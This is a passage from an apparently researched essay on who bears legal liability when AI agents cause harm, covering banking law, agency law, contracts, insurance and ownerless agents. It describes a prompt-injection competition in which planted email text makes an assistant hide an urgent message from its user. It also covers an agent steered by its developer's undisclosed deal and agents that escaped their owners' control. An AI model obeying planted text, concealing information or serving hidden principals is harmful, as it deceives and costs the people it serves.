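The largest public measurement of agent hijacking comes from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it.

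The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message. The participants could read the whole conversation in advance and retry as often as they liked, which real attackers usually can't.

Newer models are harder to hijack. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks from a follow-up competition, chosen because they worked on several models. The chance of a successful attack was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For the best model from another company, the figure was 16.5% within 15 attempts. In a separate test of 129 browsing tasks, attackers hijacked Opus 5 in 11 when it had no extra safeguards and in none when it had them. Anthropic was testing its own product, but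 Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, though he still considers prevention impossible in general. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September model, Claude Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every such test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

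A low success rate can still mean many victims, because many agents can read the same planted page. If 100,000 agents read it and it hijacked 0.2% of them, the stranger who planted it would control 200. But a user who regrets a payment can't simply blame prompt injection. Because these attacks succeed so rarely, a court should expect the user to produce the planted text or explain why no copy exists.

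### Forged signatures, stolen cards and impostors

Banking law has long divided losses between two innocent parties when the thief has disappeared. In the United States, a bank generally can't charge a customer for a cheque if someone forged the customer's signature, because the customer never ordered the payment. But a customer whose carelessness helped the forger may bear some or all of the loss. For similar reasons, US law limits a customer's liability for a stolen credit card to $50. Both rules put most of the loss on institutions that can improve how they verify payments and spread the cost among many customers.

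The firm's own agent made the $4,000 payment with genuine credentials, but the firm would like a court to treat it like a forgery. The bank could point instead to the rule that applies when a con man poses as a supplier and persuades the bookkeeper to write him a cheque. The signature is genuine, and the firm usually bears the loss unless a bank handled the cheque carelessly.

The choice between these rules depends on whether the agent is more like a signature stamp that the stranger got hold of and used, or a bookkeeper whom the stranger deceived. Treating the agent as a tool, like the stamp, usually makes users pay for its unexpected actions, but here it could help the user. UNCITRAL's model law attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and a firm could argue that the stranger was the one using the agent to send $4,000 to the stranger's account.

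American consumers may have a better argument than firms that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorised. The official commentary on Regulation E treats a bank transfer as unauthorised if the person who started it obtained the customer's card or login by fraud. Someone who hijacks an agent controls the payment in much the same way, but without obtaining the login. A court could extend the rule to cover this, though the wording doesn't require it to. British banks have had to go further since October 2024, refunding most consumers and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which is sensible because the receiving bank gave the fraudster an account. It is unclear whether a payment by a deceived agent would qualify for a refund.

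These rules cover only payments. If a hijacked agent deletes a stranger's files, the stranger has to rely on tort law, and the hijacking makes the claim harder. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises a paper on such cases by the Australian legal scholar Adrian McCullagh. A third party's crime can break the causal link between a company's conduct and the harm. McCullagh concludes that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. Courts also can't easily infer carelessness from the accident itself, because that usually requires the defendant to have had exclusive control, and someone else was controlling the hijacked system. McCullagh sees a gap in the remedies for victims and thinks legislators should consider strict liability or compulsory insurance.

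Until they act, the outcome will depend largely on who left out an available safeguard. A firm that switched off its agent's protections to save time has a weak claim against the bank or the developer. A consumer who used the agent with its normal settings and couldn't have seen the white text has a much stronger claim.

### When the developer also has a say

In the second group of cases, nobody hijacks the agent, but the user was never the only one directing it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, so the delegation credential, the order and the payment record all look as they would if the agent had simply followed the user's instructions. The user may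 never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law has no adequate way to deal with companies in this position. Lee says the developers who design, build and market an agent have a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence on what it does, even while it supposedly acts for the user, and calls these developers "shadow principals". Their influence is incomplete because the user still sets the task. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the same term for a wider group that included platforms and advertisers.

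Agency law has rules for people who serve two principals. An estate agent who acts for both the buyer and the seller of a house normally needs the informed consent of both. But a shopper can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may have no reason to ask about it. To deal with this, Lee wants to rework agency law's existing tools rather than abandon them.

One objection to Lee's idea is that every manufacturer shapes what its product does, yet a carmaker is not considered the driver's second principal. This objection is persuasive when the developer only trained the agent in the ordinary way. If poor training makes an agent misread prices, for example, product liability describes the problem better. Lee's idea fits the $450 purchase more closely because the developer profited from that particular choice and could change the agent's instructions at any time. However, the developer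 and the seller would hold the evidence, as with the sponsored laptop.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, start from the duties that American law imposes on people who delegate work. An employer who hires a driver without checking for a licence may be liable for negligent selection, and one who ignores complaints about the driver's speeding may be liable for negligent supervision. They apply both ideas to AI agents, so a user who gives an agent a job it is unsuited to may have selected it negligently. If that agent hands part of the job to another agent, Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision is the more likely claim, because the user didn't choose the second agent.

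These duties are useful because they concern the user's own conduct, so nobody has to decide whether software can commit a wrong. But Gabison and Xian recognise that users are often poorly placed to carry them out. A user may be unable to detect a defect in an agent, or to correct one they do find. The economic theory of the "least-cost avoider" would place liability on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply, which here is often the company that provides the agent. That company can fairly object that it can't foresee every use its customers will find for the agent.

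### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit over job applications shows one way to take legal action against the company behind the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants because of their race, age or disability.

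US employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed Mobley's claim against Workday to go ahead on that basis. On the facts he alleged, employers had given Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject. She contrasted this with the maker of a spreadsheet program, who takes no part in the decision. She was also concerned about a gap in the law. If a vendor secretly designed a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, the employers using it wouldn't have intended to discriminate, and the vendor might escape liability unless the law treated it as their agent.

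Lin did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, again without deciding that question.

The agent in Lin's decision was Workday itself, so she didn't have to decide whether its software could be anyone's agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) likewise suggests that a company such as the imaginary literary agency LitAI, whose AI agent carries out transactions, could be its customer's legal agent. *Mobley* gives this idea only limited support, because the law of contract and negligence lacks the discrimination statutes' express mention of agents.

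### The user or the developer?

The case for holding the user responsible is that the user chose the task, decided which accounts to connect and benefits from the work. A business also knows things about its work that no developer could, such as which files are irreplaceable. An injured stranger can usually find the user more easily than the software's makers. In England, an employer may also be vicariously liable for an employee who causes harm by using AI at work, according to Solicitors Journal's summary of a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers.

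The case for holding the developer responsible is that one change to the software can prevent the same harm for every customer. The developer also holds the test results, the reports from other customers and often the logs. If only users are liable, the company with the best evidence has little reason to produce it. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

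Under some proposals, who is liable depends on the case. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest two, where the user closely oversees a narrow task, liability stays mainly with the user. It begins to move to the developer at levels three and four, and falls more heavily on the developer at level five, where the agent decides and acts almost alone. Interface takes the idea from British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat isn't responsible for how the car drives itself.

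The comparison is weak because the user of an AI agent can often turn off every approval request with one setting, whereas a passenger can't make an ordinary car drive itself. Under a simple version of the scale, changing that setting would move the agent up a level and shift some of the liability to the developer. Interface does expect users to take reasonable care in configuring an agent. To give that expectation weight, courts would have to ask who chose the level of autonomy.

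*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) classifies the interaction instead of the agent. It distinguishes cases where the user treats the agent purely as a tool, where the two plan together, and where the agent drifts away on its own. Ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings would still govern the tool cases. This classification has the advantage of allowing the same agent to fall into different categories on different days, and the conversation log would often show which one applied. But an injured stranger wouldn't know whom to sue until someone had read the log.

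It is probably fairest to let a stranger injured by a business's agent claim the whole loss from the business, which could then recover a share from the developer. The two companies could argue about levels and logs after the stranger had received the money. A private user is less able to pay first and sue later, so the stranger should be able to claim from the developer more readily in that case.

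### What the contract says

A user may be unable to recover a share of the loss from the developer if the user has already agreed not to. Solicitors Journal calls contract an important starting point because agreements connect most companies in the AI supply chain, and the parties can generally decide among themselves who is liable for an agent's actions.

The terms of two widely used products leave much of the risk with the customer. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms make users responsible for "Actions", meaning the things Claude does in response to their requests. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, even if an agent had destroyed a year of work. Companies revise their terms often, so anyone with a dispute needs the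 version in force when the agent acted.

Business customers may also give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's loss. The same OpenAI terms require a business to "indemnify and hold harmless" OpenAI against third parties' claims that arise from the business's use of the service. For example, if a design studio's agent deleted a client's archive and the client won $50,000 from OpenAI, the studio might have to repay OpenAI the $50,000 and its legal costs. The terms don't require this promise from individuals.

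In their business terms, both companies in turn promise to indemnify customers against certain claims, mainly that the service infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. That is useful to a publisher, but it wouldn't help the design studio, because its agent copied nothing.

Gabison and Xian think contracts are a good way to divide these risks, if legislators and courts first make clear who is liable when there is no contract. Two companies with lawyers can then negotiate a price for taking on a risk. Interface warns, however, that businesses that deploy AI often bear too much of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power than the developers. Consumers can only accept the terms or use another product.

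Consumer law limits the effect of the terms. In Britain, a company can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. The European Union has similar rules, and its new Product Liability Directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability under the directive. American courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair, or "unconscionable", term, but they regularly uphold limits on damages. The $240 limit might therefore be enforceable in some countries but not others.

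A contract also can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The gym member in Melbourne accepted no terms from Anthropic or OpenClaw, so no liability cap in those terms would limit a claim against either. But the terms don't give the member any rights either, and an indemnity between two companies doesn't help an injured stranger if neither company is liable.

### When the responsible person can't pay

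A user found liable for $2 million may have only $5,000. Companies normally insure against this risk, but many ordinary business policies predate AI agents, and insurers have begun to exclude these agents from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which would apply to almost any use of AI.

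Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a given year. If the losses are independent, it should expect about 100 claims, worth $1 million in total, and will very rarely see more than 130. If all the customers run agents on the same model and an attacker finds a flaw in it, all 10,000 could claim in the same week, for $100 million.

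Other companies have begun to sell or arrange insurance for AI systems. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched insurance for losses caused by AI systems that don't perform as expected. The same year, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began auditing agents against its own safety standard and arranging insurance for those that meet it. Such policies could also improve the evidence of what agents did, since an insurer can refuse to cover a company that doesn't keep proper logs. But voluntary insurance appeals most to careful companies, even though the people harmed by careless companies need it more.

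This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory. Interface again refers to British law on self-driving cars, under which the insurer compensates the injured person promptly and then recovers the money from whichever company was at fault. The injured person doesn't have to work out whether the sensor, the software or the owner caused the crash. A similar system for agents would be valuable in the shared-control cases, where finding the cause can take years.

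The comparison is less helpful for enforcement. A car has a number plate, and the police can stop a driver who has no insurance. Someone can run free agent software at home without anybody knowing, and even a small premium may discourage them from registering it. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates the victims of drivers nobody can trace, and all motor insurers contribute to it. AI companies could finance a similar fund. It would have to guard against invented claims, because a person can make up a story about an unknown agent more easily than they can fake a physical injury.

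### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Some agents may have no owner to insure. A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society has proposed a way of sorting agents that includes them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain ask how dangerous an agent is and whether a person or organisation answers for it. They name the four combinations after animals:

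| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody identifiable answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian, such as a city's chatbot that gives bad legal advice | Fox, such as an agent that spreads false rumours about a programmer |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull, such as a system that prioritises patients in an emergency room | Wolf, such as an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

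The model is medieval English law. The Charter of the Forest, issued in 1217, confirmed that large dogs living in the royal forests had to have three claws cut from a forefoot so that they couldn't chase the king's deer. The owner of a dog that still had its claws paid a fine of three shillings. According to Farrar, people largely tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves. These categories were practical, since a fine is useful only if the animal has an owner.

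Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) describes a paper that bases rules for AI on this history. Agents with owners would wear a "digital collar", an identifier that lists their capabilities and names the person responsible for them. Agents without an identifiable owner could incorporate, giving them a legal identity that a court could deal with. To use the open internet, an incorporated agent would need assets or insurance to pay for any harm. Boddy et al. expect that some of these agents would choose to incorporate because they would otherwise lose access. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock compares this to the story of wolves becoming dogs by behaving well at the edge of a village in return for food. He suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without a collar, while a shop might let it browse but not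 buy.

The collar is the more practical half of the plan, but an agent can evade it, as it can other identifiers, by pretending to be a human visitor. Under incorporation, a person who wants to take risks with other people's money could set up an agent as a company, give it the minimum assets and leave it with the liability. Courts sometimes make the owners of an ordinary company pay when they have abused it in this way, but here the owner would have kept their name out of the records. The required insurance would therefore have to reflect the harm the agent could do, and a low fixed minimum would make the problem worse.

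It is also unclear how many wolves exist. Weinstock's example of a fox appears to be MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a programmer online, but someone later said anonymously that they had run it. Farrar offers the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was running those agents and said so within days. In both cases the agents had escaped their owners' control, and the owners were hidden or slow to notice. Boddy et al. do distinguish an obscured principal from a missing one. Better tracing can identify an obscured principal but can't help when there is none.

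Weinstock's most plausible examples of missing owners are less dramatic. One is an agent that somebody set up for a task and forgot, and that keeps running after the task is over. Another is a task that passes through thousands of layers of agents until nobody can connect the final act to a request. Even a forgotten agent needs a computer and usually a paid account, so someone is paying to run it. A rule requiring hosting companies to shut down agents whose owners stop responding would deal with many forgotten agents without giving any of them a legal identity.

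### The four cases side by side

| Case | What the trail proves | What it leaves open | Proposal that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger hijacks the agent | The user's agent acted with valid credentials, and a saved copy of what it read may contain the planted text | Who planted the text, and whether the user, the bank or the developer bears the loss | Refund rules like those for stolen cards, or the strict liability and compulsory insurance that McCullagh would consider |
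| Several parties shaped the act | The user set the task and the agent took the step | How far the developer's training, instructions or commercial deals influenced it | Lee's reworked agency law, or Interface's shift of liability towards developers as autonomy rises |
| Contract terms decide | Which terms the user accepted, and when | Whether a court will enforce them, and what a stranger can claim | Laws against unfair terms, and rights against manufacturers that no contract can remove |
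| Nobody can pay, or nobody owns the agent | What the agent did, and perhaps which account or computer it used | Who ran it, or where the money will come from | Compulsory insurance with a fund for untraced agents, or the Berkman Klein group's collars and incorporation |
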